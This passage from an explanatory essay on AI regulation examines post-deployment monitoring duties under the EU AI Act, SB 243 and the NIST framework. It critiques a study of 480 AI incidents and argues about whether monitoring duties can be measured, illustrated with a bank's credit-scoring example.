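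SB 243 is narrower than the AI Act's rules, but it requires every operator to produce a count of referrals. The count will be hard to interpret, because a doubling in a year could mean that more users are in distress or that the operator made its filter more sensitive. It also leaves out everyone the filter missed. To estimate how many users that is, the operator would have to search conversations without a referral, as the bank does when it reads a random sample.

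### 480 incidents compared with the rules

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure whether there is any evidence of duties of this kind when an AI system fails. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after deployment, then removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit, which left 480 incidents.

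A program searched the reports and the database's labels for evidence about compliance with provisions of the AI Act, EU data protection law and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. For example, it counted words about recalls or shutdowns as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. It rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

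| What the program looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A serious-incident report (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST framework) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal (NIST framework) | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Data protection impact assessment | Evidence in 0.4% |

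Calling the missing evidence "non-compliance" is misleading, because the AI Act's monitoring duties didn't yet apply to any of these incidents, and many happened outside the EU. Journalists who report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice also seldom mention whether its maker had a monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents may reflect a gap in reporting, and state that they aren't making legal findings.

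Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. Of the 24, 87.5% were at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The paper infers that internal monitoring is strongly linked to compliance and may directly improve it.

Much of this gap follows from how the program decided whether a company complied with the duty to monitor. It used the way the incident was detected, along with words about monitoring, so an incident detected by a company's monitoring was very likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The percentages correspond to about 21 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. The study doesn't measure whether companies that detected their own faults also repaired them faster or harmed fewer people, which would be more informative.

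Mumtaz and colleagues point out a similar problem with the 95% found by outsiders. The figure covers only failures that became public, so it can't show how many faults companies catch themselves. If a bank notices that its assistant is quoting the wrong fee and corrects it within hours, the case will probably never reach a public database.

Nobody has yet compared the program's ratings with those of legal experts, which Mumtaz and colleagues leave to future research. Keyword searches can easily go wrong here, since a report might mention a suspended employee rather than a suspended system. The paper's results don't support its conclusion that binding duties appear to work better than voluntary ones, because it found better compliance with the voluntary NIST framework than with the AI Act, which wasn't yet binding on these points.

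The study is more useful as a baseline, because it shows how little was public about monitoring before the AI Act's duties began. If someone repeats it in 2030 and gets the same result for European high-risk systems, the duties will have produced few records that outsiders can see.

### Do the duties ask for more than anyone can measure?

In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026) argues that the law has moved ahead of the technology. Drawing on the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, he stresses that there is no standard method for detecting drift and no agreed definition of an incident. He expects that without technical standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans, companies will be unsure what regulators want.

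He is right that methods are missing. In credit scoring, as with blocked payments, the bank's decision removes the evidence, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore couldn't fully comply with a law that only told it to measure the tool's accuracy.

But the bank could find the fault in the three districts by comparing approval rates before and after an update, without knowing who would have repaid. It can also find unfiled disputes without a perfect way to judge conversations. Lawmakers can require checks like these now, and waiting for a complete science of monitoring would leave easily detectable faults in place for years.

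Duties can also produce the data needed for better methods. Nobody can compare incidents across companies until the companies report them in the same form, and few would volunteer to go first. Mumtaz and colleagues similarly argue that obligations must be specific enough to generate auditable records. The Commission's draft already gives companies a working definition of a malfunction and a reporting form to comment on. DORA goes further, with standard templates and a glossary for financial firms' incident reports.

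A monitoring duty can just as easily produce useless records. If a provider may choose its own measures, it has a reason to choose those that are cheap to collect and look good, such as response times or the overall approval rate. The bank would then have a monitoring plan and monthly reports but wouldn't know that people in three districts can no longer get a loan. This is a serious weakness of Article 72 as it stands, because "actively and systematically" describes how a provider should collect data but not which data would reveal harm.

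The Commission's template could correct much of this. It could have providers report results by group as well as overall, the share of outcomes that a person has checked, and how large a fault the monitoring would be likely to miss. The incident form could also record who first noticed each problem. Regulators would then know how often companies find their own faults, at least among serious incidents, without inferring it from news reports.
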